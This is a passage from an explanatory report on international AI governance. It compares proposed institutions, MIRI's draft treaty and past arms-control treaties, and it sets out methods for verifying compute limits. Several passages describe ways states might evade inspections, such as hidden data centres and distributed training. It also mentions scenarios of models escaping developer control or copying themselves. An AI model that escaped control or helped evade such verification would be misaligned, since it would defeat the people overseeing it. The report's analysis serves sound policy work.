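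International scientific assessments can take a lot of work. Ho and colleagues note that a recent one by the UN's climate panel had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. In 2023 they found far less research on the dangers of advanced AI than on climate change, and they worried that governments would fight over an AI panel's membership and findings. They suggest that smaller, less formal panels might keep up better with the technology. The UN's new AI panel has only 40 members, which may help it work faster, but because new generations of models keep appearing, it still has less time to reach a conclusion than climate scientists have.

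A duty to report accidents would require a little more of governments. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes as a model the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization and help trace their source. An AI version could require a government to tell others when a model escapes its developer's control. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing does not require this. Governments might accept such a duty more readily than inspections because it applies only after something has gone wrong, but they could still conceal an escaped model, as they can conceal an outbreak.

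### An agency that inspects

The IAEA's inspectors visit nuclear sites, count the material there and check it against what the country has declared. Some countries have also accepted short-notice visits and environmental sampling. If the agency finds a violation, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to check whether countries enforce their own rules on frontier AI and to help them share its benefits. He would build it gradually, starting with government safety institutes testing models together. The AI summits would then agree on common safeguards, and after that the agency would monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. This plan looked more feasible when he wrote it in 2024. The network of safety institutes still excludes China, and the summits have since turned towards investment.

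An agency of this kind would supply the evidence that players in a trust game lack. It would also detect cheating sooner. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals could keep to a slower pace only if cheating was detected within 19 months, so even slow inspections might be enough.

The IAEA is a poor model in one respect, because its inspections are voluntary for the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, which include the United States and China. The same five can also veto action by the Security Council. An exact copy for AI would make inspections mandatory for most countries but voluntary for the two that build nearly all frontier AI. A closer precedent is the START treaty, signed in 1991, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases.

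### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify that a country has adequate rules and enforces them. National regulators would deal with the companies, and the organization would inspect a company only if the company's own government asked it to. This should reassure governments worried that foreign inspectors will steal secrets. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits how well countries supervise aviation, and a country can close its airspace to airlines from countries that fall short.

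Certified countries would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse imports that contain or depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Suppose a country gains $10 billion a year by leaving its AI developers alone and earns $12 billion a year in profit from exports that depend on AI. If certified countries buy half of those exports, staying out costs it $6 billion, so it doesn't join. Once they buy more than five-sixths, staying out costs more than $10 billion, and the country is better off joining. Each new member therefore makes it more expensive for the rest to stay out.

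Countries would be tempted to keep buying from an uncertified supplier while others bore the cost of the boycott. Trager and colleagues respond that a country could lose its certificate if it failed to enforce the import ban. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them as is normally the case.

A boycott of goods that depend on uncertified AI would work well against countries with small AI industries but much less well against the United States. Most countries depend on American models and data centres, so a boycott would hurt them at least as much as it hurt American companies. Once nearly every factory and office uses AI, it would also be hard to tell which goods depend on uncertified systems. And the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by moving its most advanced project into the armed forces.

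Belfield would apply the pressure through chips alone. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the AI agency had certified their rules. Customs officers can identify a shipment of chips more easily than a product that an uncertified model helped to design. The agreement would also offer China a way to get chips it wants, which Washington now withholds whatever China does about safety. But the offer will lose value as China's own chips improve.

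### A joint laboratory

CERN lets European countries share the cost of physics experiments that none would pay for alone. Ho and colleagues propose a similar joint laboratory for AI safety research, which would have its own computers and access to companies' models but would not build frontier systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research reduces what developers give up by slowing down, so such a laboratory could ease the race even if nobody agreed to stop.

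Companies might be reluctant to take part, because a visiting researcher could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. The laboratory might also draw safety specialists away from the companies whose systems most need them. Still, Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if every other initiative failed, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. American and Soviet scientists likewise shared an interest in nuclear safety. A study of that cooperation in Hatz's review found that complex safety technology was the hardest to share, because explaining it meant revealing secrets. Methods for testing models would probably be easier to share than methods for controlling them.

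A more ambitious laboratory would build frontier AI itself, while its members banned everyone else from doing so. This would address the cause of the race in RAND's model, which is the gap between first and second place, because co-owners of a single project have no such gap between them. But each member would have to believe that the others had no secret project at home. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that the project could become powerful relative to any of its members, which makes it an unusual thing for governments to want. Belfield's version begins with the United States and its allies and leaves agreements with adversaries until last. It would be easier to start, but Beijing would see it as a larger competitor.

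### One draft treaty in detail

The most complete draft of a ban is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's researchers believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The draft's fifteen articles develop the idea of a shorter one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed a worldwide moratorium based on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The United States and China would sign the 2025 agreement first, and other countries would join later.

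**Training limits.** The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives these thresholds:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

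These limits are very low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or 20 times the ban threshold. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be fatal.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. A new Coalition Technical Body would oversee these facilities, track new chips from the factory and approve sales.

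The limit on chips slows anyone who tries to break the limit on training. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a legal cluster of 16 would need roughly a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the level at which training is banned. At the same speed, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could in theory reach that level in ten minutes. No real training run would use them all so efficiently, but a government that expelled the inspectors could finish an illegal run before anybody organised a response.

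Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. Scrapping the chips and the factories would give other countries perhaps a decade to react, but it would also end many uses of AI that the draft is meant to protect, so they chose to keep the chips and rely on inspectors.

Research has been reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what now takes 10²⁶. A single discovery can reduce the number even faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of progress at once.

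The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions also cover research on more efficient AI chips and on ways to train one model across many small sites, which would undermine the chip limit. Work on medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other narrow uses could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, few enough for governments to interview. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft to accept, since they would make it illegal to pursue or share some scientific ideas.

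The developer of a training run between the two thresholds would hand over its code, data and an estimate of the computation required. The technical body could monitor the run and pause it. Members could also request short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, protect whistleblowers and use their own spies. The draft borrows short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no member of that convention requested one in its first 25 years.

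**Enforcement.** A member accused of cheating would have five days to respond. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could order more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, members could launch limited cyber or military attacks on a site developing superintelligence.

These terms would fix two of the weaknesses in MAIM, the proposal that rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage. They set a limit in advance and provide inspectors who can tell when anyone exceeds it. But the council decides unanimously, so either power could block a finding against itself unless the rules stop an accused member from voting.

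**Withdrawal.** A country would give 12 months' notice before leaving the treaty. During that time, the other countries could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate. It would be unusual for a great power to do so while leaving, and a government that wanted to build superintelligence might simply stop complying.

Finke prefers four months' notice before leaving an agreement, because members might need to leave quickly to stay ahead if a country outside it started building a large data centre. He notes that the fastest one so far took about four months to build. A shorter notice period makes an agreement safer to join, but gives the remaining members less warning.

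Scher and colleagues would keep the limits until researchers broadly agreed on how to control superintelligence, which might take decades. Finke surveyed several arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set out conditions for completing its work. He suggests that a new organisation spend five years working out such conditions for AI. If members couldn't then agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let them lapse. This would probably make the treaty easier to sign, but companies that expected the limits to lapse would prepare to resume the race on the day they did.

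MIRI's draft would pass all four tests of effective governance if it were in force, so it is good evidence that someone can design such an institution, at least on paper. However, Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have the political will to agree to it. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, warns that its writers are not policymakers or well versed in international law.

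MIRI expects governments to work up to binding limits on AI in stages. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI against each other's critical infrastructure and by tracking chips at home. They would then open secure lines between senior officials, warn each other of major training runs and test inspection methods together. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but they have skipped the first.

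### Red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for much less. Maria Ressa announced it at the UN in September 2025, with support from more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement robustly. Its examples include giving AI control over nuclear launches and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human approval. With less than a month left, no such agreement exists, although American and Chinese presidents have affirmed that humans should control nuclear weapons.

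| | MIRI's draft | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
|---|---|---|
| What it would limit | The amount of training, and some research | Particular uses and behaviours |
| What developers would give up | Any new frontier model | Only systems that cross a line |
| When a breach would show | Before or during training | Often only after training |
| Detail on enforcement | Fifteen articles | Left to governments |

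Red lines should be easier to accept because they don't restrict most commercial AI. They also track danger more closely than the size of a training run does, since a large run may produce a harmless model and a small run a dangerous one. But Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. By then someone may have stolen it. Finke adds that nobody has yet defined capability levels precisely enough to stop a determined developer from getting around them.

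How much a treaty slows the race depends on what governments agree to ban. A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons would make war less likely, but both countries could keep building more capable models as fast as before. Banning systems that can improve themselves without human direction would slow the race, so it would meet far more resistance.

Another public appeal, the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, is closer to MIRI's position. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans took a similar view.

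### What earlier treaties suggest

The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the UN in 1946, would have given an international authority control over all dangerous nuclear work. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Either order would have left one side exposed in the meantime, and the two countries never agreed on one.

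MIRI's draft would raise the same question of who moves first. If American companies stopped training first, Washington would have to trust that China had declared all its chips, including the smuggled ones. If China declared its chips first, it would reveal how far behind it was while American companies kept training. Both countries would risk less by taking small steps on the same day, which is a good argument for MIRI's staged approach.

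The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded by offering a trade. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they received help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear-armed states would work towards disarmament. About 190 states are members, although India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A similar offer of chips and models might persuade many countries not to develop frontier AI, which most of them could not afford to build anyway. It would do little to restrain the countries leading in AI, just as the treaty has not led the nuclear-armed states to give up their weapons.

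Because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, it did not prevent the secret Soviet programme, and its members have been unable to settle their accusations against each other. A country that has complied has no accepted way to prove it. According to Finke, the United States alleges that Russia and North Korea have broken the treaty, while Russia alleges the same of the United States.

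The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to draw countries in. Members could not trade those chemicals with non-members, so as membership grew, outsiders lost both suppliers and customers. Every UN member eventually joined. This is the best evidence that the trade rules proposed by Trager and colleagues could work. But a country that stayed outside an AI agreement might hope to gain lasting power over everyone else, and would accept a great deal of lost trade for that chance, whereas staying outside the protocol offered only a shrinking market for refrigerants and aerosols.

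The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is perhaps the closest parallel to a cap on AI training, because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had built yet. The great powers built fewer battleships but competed in cruisers, smaller ships that the treaty's limit on total tonnage did not cover. Japan gave notice of its withdrawal in 1934, and the limits ended two years later. AI developers would have the same incentive to shift their effort to whatever a treaty did not limit.

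### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Because so many proposals borrow from nuclear history, the differences between nuclear technology and AI matter a good deal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as the strongest precedents for binding rules backed by inspections. Hatz finds that most of the studies she reviewed are more cautious about an IAEA for AI.

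Trained AI models are easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A country that wants a second bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but a thief who steals a model's weights has the whole model and can make more copies for almost nothing. Inspectors can still do useful work after a country has enriched its uranium, but they may be too late once an AI model has been trained. Chips are also harder to find than nuclear material because they give off no radiation.

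Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. AI also changes within months. By 1946 every government knew from Hiroshima what an atomic bomb did. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and governments still disagree about whether advanced AI could.

Some of the differences make AI easier to govern. Belfield notes that each product on the list of controlled nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. In a study that Hatz includes, Mauricio Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that international inspectors need substantially different things from chips than national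 regulators do, so tools built for domestic law may not be enough.

Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is useful even where it fails, both as a warning against plans like Baruch's that seem to lock in one country's lead and as a reminder that governments once seriously discussed giving up their most powerful weapon. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they give little support to copying nuclear institutions.

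### Speed, enforcement and power

Many people doubt that diplomacy can keep up with AI. *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and a co-author, argues that AI improves faster than governments can write rules for it. It calls the nuclear model outdated and proposes that companies sign agreements alongside states. Belfield admits that the institutions he proposes might take years or decades to set up.

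Diplomats can move faster when they want to. In 1985 they signed a general convention on the ozone layer that set no binding limits, and two years later they agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Trager and colleagues suggest that governments settle the structure of a new organisation within six months of a summit and leave the detailed standards for later. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could update the training limits without a new treaty, and in an emergency its head could change them alone for up to 30 days.

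Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their plan would work if governments adopted it then, but warned that it depended on stopping before AI could do much of the work of AI research. A model with that ability would be dangerous to run as well as to train, so inspectors would also have to monitor how people used existing systems. Each year of delay is likely to make an eventual agreement more intrusive, and the plan that governments did not adopt in 2025 may no longer be enough.

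Enforcement is harder, because nobody can fine the United States or China against its will, and an attack on either could start a nuclear war. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He mentions a stronger arrangement, in which members could shut down one another's AI infrastructure by withholding digital keys, but he does not rely on it because the technology does not exist yet.

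Great powers sometimes accept limits that nobody can force on them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missiles. If both sides fear losing control of AI enough to be in a trust game, where each would hold back as long as the other did, the prospect of a renewed race may be enough to deter cheating. The objection that nobody can enforce a treaty is therefore decisive when the governments don't believe in the danger, but much weaker when they do. At present the US government doesn't seem to believe in it.

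The remaining worry is that a treaty would itself create a dangerous power. MIRI's draft would place most of the world's AI chips under the supervision of two governments, one of them a dictatorship, and have officials keep track of researchers. Countries without a seat on the council would have to accept limits that the United States and China could change by agreeing with each other.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They also propose narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control. Their comparison is persuasive if one expects superintelligence soon, but less so otherwise, because the treaty would definitely bring surveillance and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent is doubtful.

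The danger also varies greatly between designs. A scientific panel has almost no power to abuse. Under certification, national regulators keep most of the authority, and Trager and colleagues propose board seats for countries without frontier companies. An inspectorate learns secrets but owns no advanced AI. A joint laboratory with a monopoly on building frontier AI would hold the power that makes AI hegemony frightening, and its members would need some way to stop whoever ran it from keeping that power for themselves.

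## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

A treaty that limits AI development needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply, because no party will hold back for long without evidence that the others are doing the same. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, considers perfect verification impossible. Wagman would settle for making cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that it is no longer worthwhile.

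Governments demand more certainty about compliance when a hidden breach could do them more harm. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that governments agreed to ban chemical weapons only after spending decades working out how to verify the ban. Governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors partly because the great powers doubted that secret breaches would seriously threaten them. The naval limits of 1922 needed no inspectors because nobody thought a country could hide a fleet. Frontier AI work has high stakes and is hard to see from outside, so chemical weapons are probably the closest of these cases.

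### How soon cheating has to come to light

Suppose two countries agree to hold back. Each gets a payoff of 3 a year while both keep the agreement, and 1 a year if both race. A country that cheats in secret gets 5 a year until its rival finds out, and then both race for ever. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next month relative to this one, and *L* the number of months before the cheating comes to light. Cheating is then worth as much as a steady 5 − 4δ^*L* a year, while restraint is worth 3. Restraint holds if

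δ^*L* ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = ½

The rival has to discover the cheating within about 13 months if δ is 0.95, and within about 6 months if δ is 0.90. Both governments are impatient, since the first values a benefit a year away at 54% of the same benefit today, and the second at 28%.

The chance of a decisive breakthrough would shorten these limits. Suppose each month of secret work brings a 5% chance of a discovery that lets the cheater keep collecting 5 a year forever. The same formula then applies with 0.95 × δ in place of δ.

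| Weight on the next month (δ) | Limit if no breakthrough is possible | Limit with a 5% chance each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 months | 6 months |
| 0.90 | 6 months | 4 months |

If three months of secret work were certain to win the race, a check that took four months to detect it would be useless, no matter how patient the two governments were.

Harack and colleagues point out that even a short-sighted government will cooperate if its rival can detect and respond to cheating quickly. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that pacing is harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its capabilities. In the example, the limit applies to all the time before the rival responds, including months spent arguing about the evidence.

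### The methods compared

Inspectors have to confirm that the data centres they know about do only what their owners say, and that no hidden ones exist. No single method does both well, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes several largely independent layers of verification. A state that defeats one layer still has to defeat the rest.

| Method | What it can detect | Secrets it may expose | Readiness |
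|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Contradictions in a state's own account | Only what the state reports | Available now |
| Chip accounting | New chips that never reach a monitored site | Who buys chips, and how many | Feasible now if manufacturers cooperate |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Where sites are and how big they are | Available now |
| On-site inspection | Missing chips and undeclared equipment | Possibly models, code and military work | Has precedents, but needs procedures for AI |
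| Devices attached to chips | Work that differs from the declared work | Little, if the design is sound | Needs months or years of development |
| Features inside chips | Forbidden work, in the most detail | Little, but rivals may suspect a hidden function | Some exist, and new ones need several years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | Anything else that staff know | Available now |
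| National intelligence | Any breach that spies can find | Anything else they find | Available now |

### Counting the chips

An agreement would probably begin with each government declaring its data centres, chips and large training runs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Still, inspectors can test a declaration, because a data centre missing from the list is a breach even if nobody knows what it computes.

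Chip accounting follows each new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC dominates advanced packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory the chips need. Chip accounting would show competitors and foreign governments who was buying chips, but nothing about the models trained on them.

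If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few factories that make AI chips. One witness before Canada's Parliament would do this first, arguing that it would be more robust than a complicated system of technical checks, according to openparliament.ca. Checking that a factory is closed is easier than checking a training run, but the chips already sold would still work.

Those existing chips are harder to count. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends how Washington and Beijing could delay superintelligence until 2040. Its "Plan A" has the more ambitious target of tracking 98.5% of chips, according to the summary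 *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). With today's stock, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, roughly three times as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2023. They would be much less worrying if thousands of small owners held them than if one government did.

### Looking from outside

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site that draws 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. In a test by Joshua Clymer, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

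Electricity records offer a second check, if power companies share them. Data centres draw nearly constant power, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, so the records can only narrow the search. The number of sites to check also rises steeply when smaller data centres are included. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

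Both methods reveal little that a government could expect to keep secret, but neither shows whether a data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model.

### Looking inside

Inspectors on site can count chips, check the count against the declaration and confirm that equipment meant to be off stays off. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the nuclear inspectorate's tools for lessons that could apply to AI. Evaluators placed inside companies could supply some of the expertise needed, though Wagman doubts that they would reassure a rival government.

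Visits like these face what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off, because the openness that proves compliance may also make a country less secure. An inspector who can see enough to confirm what a model is might also see enough to help copy it. Chatham House says China cannot accept access to model weights, and an American company or army would be unlikely to welcome it either. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI data centres away from advanced military hardware to make future visits easier.

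They also propose a way to check the computing without showing it to the other side:

1. Devices on the data centre's network record the traffic between chips and turn it into short codes called cryptographic commitments. A code reveals nothing about the data, but nobody can later swap the data without the code failing to match.
2. The owner sends the original data to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
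3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes and test whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

If China declared that a cluster was only running an existing model for customers, Americans could verify this without seeing the model or the customers' questions.

The neutral data centre would need to repeat only a sample of the work. If it reran a random 1% of the pieces, and a banned training run consisted of 300 pieces, any of which would reveal the run, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The reruns would add only about 1% to the total computation.

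Engineers could fit such devices to existing data centres. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a working draft of a system in which network taps collect the evidence and computers with no outside connection evaluate it, so neither country has to trust the other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a similar way to record a cluster's traffic, but does not cover how to find undeclared chips.

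This is the best answer so far to China's objection, but only a partial one. China and the United States would each still have to send their most valuable models to a building that the other had helped to build, and trust that nothing leaked.

Features inside the chips could in principle give the most exact record. Some leading AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which hides data from the machine's operator and can certify which code ran. Future chips might also count their own operations or block unlicensed work. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither on-chip metering nor cryptographic proof of compliant training yet works well enough for governance. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not be sure that an American chip had no hidden function, nor could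 the United States be sure of a Huawei chip.

Chipmakers might support such features if the features opened up markets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the US government could replace blanket export bans with checks on how buyers use their chips. Ammann and Dalrymple make a similar case in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* and add that developers could prove that a model had passed certain safety tests without revealing anything else about it.

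### Staff and spies

A large AI project employs many people, and one of them may be willing to report a breach. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as simple enough to start now, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal those people are. Reports could go privately to inspectors and cover only the suspected breach, which would protect trade secrets. But a researcher in Beijing, or on a classified American project, would risk far more by speaking up than an employee of an ordinary company would.

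Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their answers. This has precedents too, but its reliability depends on how well people can lie, and the questions must be narrow enough that the interviews don't become a way to collect secrets.

National intelligence agencies will watch their rivals' AI projects whether or not a treaty provides for it. This surveillance is most useful for checking whether a declaration is complete. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could give a government reliable, continuous knowledge of everything a rival's data centres compute. Intelligence findings are also awkward to use in public, because a government may reveal how it got its evidence by presenting it, but others would have to take the government's word if it kept the evidence secret.

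### How soon the checks could be ready

Harack and colleagues judged what governments could verify in 2025 and what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
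| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate the work of data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on frontier AI would mainly depend on regulating what data centres do. Harack and colleagues think governments could design, build and install the external devices after perhaps several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Their forecast assumes difficult conditions, in which developers could train one model across many small sites, algorithms might improve rapidly, and states would use AI for secret work.

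Plan A similarly allows one to two years to develop the technology. Baker and colleagues give no date, but warn that states could probably get around both the chips and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper published on November 24 by Chinese and Western scholars, likewise says that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

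Harack and colleagues say the cost of installing the network devices at scale is unknown. They also say a government that wants more certainty might have to accept slower computing, delays and some loss of secrecy.

All these timetables depend on an effort that governments have not yet made. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes those working on the technology as a small group of engineers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* mentions a testbed with a government-funded team of attackers and a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot would have to be scaled up greatly to cover millions of chips.

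How soon governments could check an agreement also depends on what it bans. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between confirming that chips only run approved models and confirming that training stays within agreed limits. The first is probably easier, and *AI 2040* would start there, but it suits an agreement that stops all training on the monitored chips. Pacing would let some training continue, so it needs the second. Lui worries that if researchers concentrate on the first, governments may find that a complete pause is the only agreement they can verify. This would put negotiators in a poor position, because companies and governments would resist a complete pause most.

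In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya doubts that better verification would by itself persuade anyone to slow down, because governments currently judge that the rewards of faster AI outweigh the risks. But verification could matter a great deal if they changed their minds and had little time to act, which is a good reason to fund the research now, even for someone who expects no treaty soon.

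### What inspectors would probably miss

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a cap on training has to fall over time to guard against the same dangers. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ operations, in MIRI's draft treaty, to 10²⁷. A site with 10,000 H100s, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would need more than three years to reach the highest limit but 28 hours to reach the lowest. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the highest limit would have to fall to the lowest in a little over six years. Plan A assumes that states would need about ten years to build up enough computing power that nobody can track.

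Inspectors would also have to monitor how developers run approved models, because these could be used to do forbidden research. Companies run models in far more places than they train them, so inspectors would need access to much more of the ordinary economy than they would to check training. AI on mobile devices would be even harder to check, especially when the devices are weapons, which armies will not let a rival examine closely.

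Small projects are hard to detect, and a determined state could hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult, but that inspectors could not completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000. According to Harack and colleagues, a government can show what its known data centres are doing much more easily than it can prove that it has no others.

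An agreement can still be worthwhile despite these gaps. US Secretary of State George Shultz, defending the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, told senators that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but that the treaty's successive layers of checks would be good enough. For AI, whether such layers are good enough depends on what a hidden project could achieve before someone found it. A secret site is tolerable if it falls a little further behind the open frontier each month, but not if it could start an intelligence explosion.

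### What should follow a breach

Research on verification covers how to respond to violations in much less depth than how to detect them. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves to later work which responses would be proportionate and how an institution should make its decisions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) also leaves open how to respond to a confirmed breach.

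In the worked example, the only penalty is a return to racing. That hurts the country that kept the agreement as much as the one that broke it, since both drop from 3 to 1. A government might well refuse to pay that price over a late report or a doubtful reading, and a rival that expected it to refuse would not be deterred. A credible system therefore needs smaller penalties that fall mainly on the offender. It might look like this:

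| What inspectors find | Possible response |
|---|---|
| A reading that nobody can explain | Questions and an extra inspection within days |
| A late or incomplete declaration | A correction and closer monitoring |
| A refusal to let inspectors in | The same response as to a serious breach |
| A banned training run | Shutdown of the site and a halt to chip sales |
| A government that carries on regardless | Release of the other parties from their limits |

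Baker and colleagues support treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach, as nuclear inspectors may do. Otherwise a state that had violated the agreement could avoid being caught by refusing to let inspectors in.

Trade threats could add to the pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Washington should threaten to restrict trade to bring China into a pacing deal. The same threat could follow a breach, but like a trade boycott, it would restrain the United States less than China.

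Wagman suggests that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the share of AI research done by AI alone or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If a sign appeared, specified work would slow or pause before a dangerous capability arrived. This would avoid some accusations, because a country would only have to prove that the sign had appeared, not that the other had acted in bad faith. But AI's share of research is already growing, so any threshold low enough to be safe might soon stop that work for everyone.

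Someone still has to decide whether a breach has occurred. If the accused country can veto the finding, as the unanimous council in MIRI's draft might allow, a serious breach could go unanswered. If each country judges for itself, a government that wants to leave the agreement can invent a violation. Chatham House warns that enforcement becomes impossible when the parties continually dispute compliance. As a compromise, technical staff from both countries could publish the facts by a fixed deadline, and each government could then choose from the agreed penalties. Governments could still disagree, but an obvious lie would be more embarrassing and a long delay would be harder.

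Shutting down chips remotely needs stricter rules, because a device that can stop a forbidden training run can also stop a hospital's computers. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown. That protects against abuse, but if the accused is one of those parties, it could veto the shutdown.

Neither government is yet well organised to make such decisions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and military bodies with a stake in AI safety, as well as newer technical networks, but finds no body in Beijing with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. It describes a similar problem in Washington. If a response must come within six months of a breach and inspectors need four months to find the breach, the two governments have two months to agree on the facts and act, and they could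 easily spend that long working out who should answer the accusation.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, advises the American government to use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two sides could begin by naming the officials who would receive evidence of a breach and setting a deadline for their reply. Neither step would require opening a data centre to inspection.

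## Agreements among a few states and the sharing of benefits

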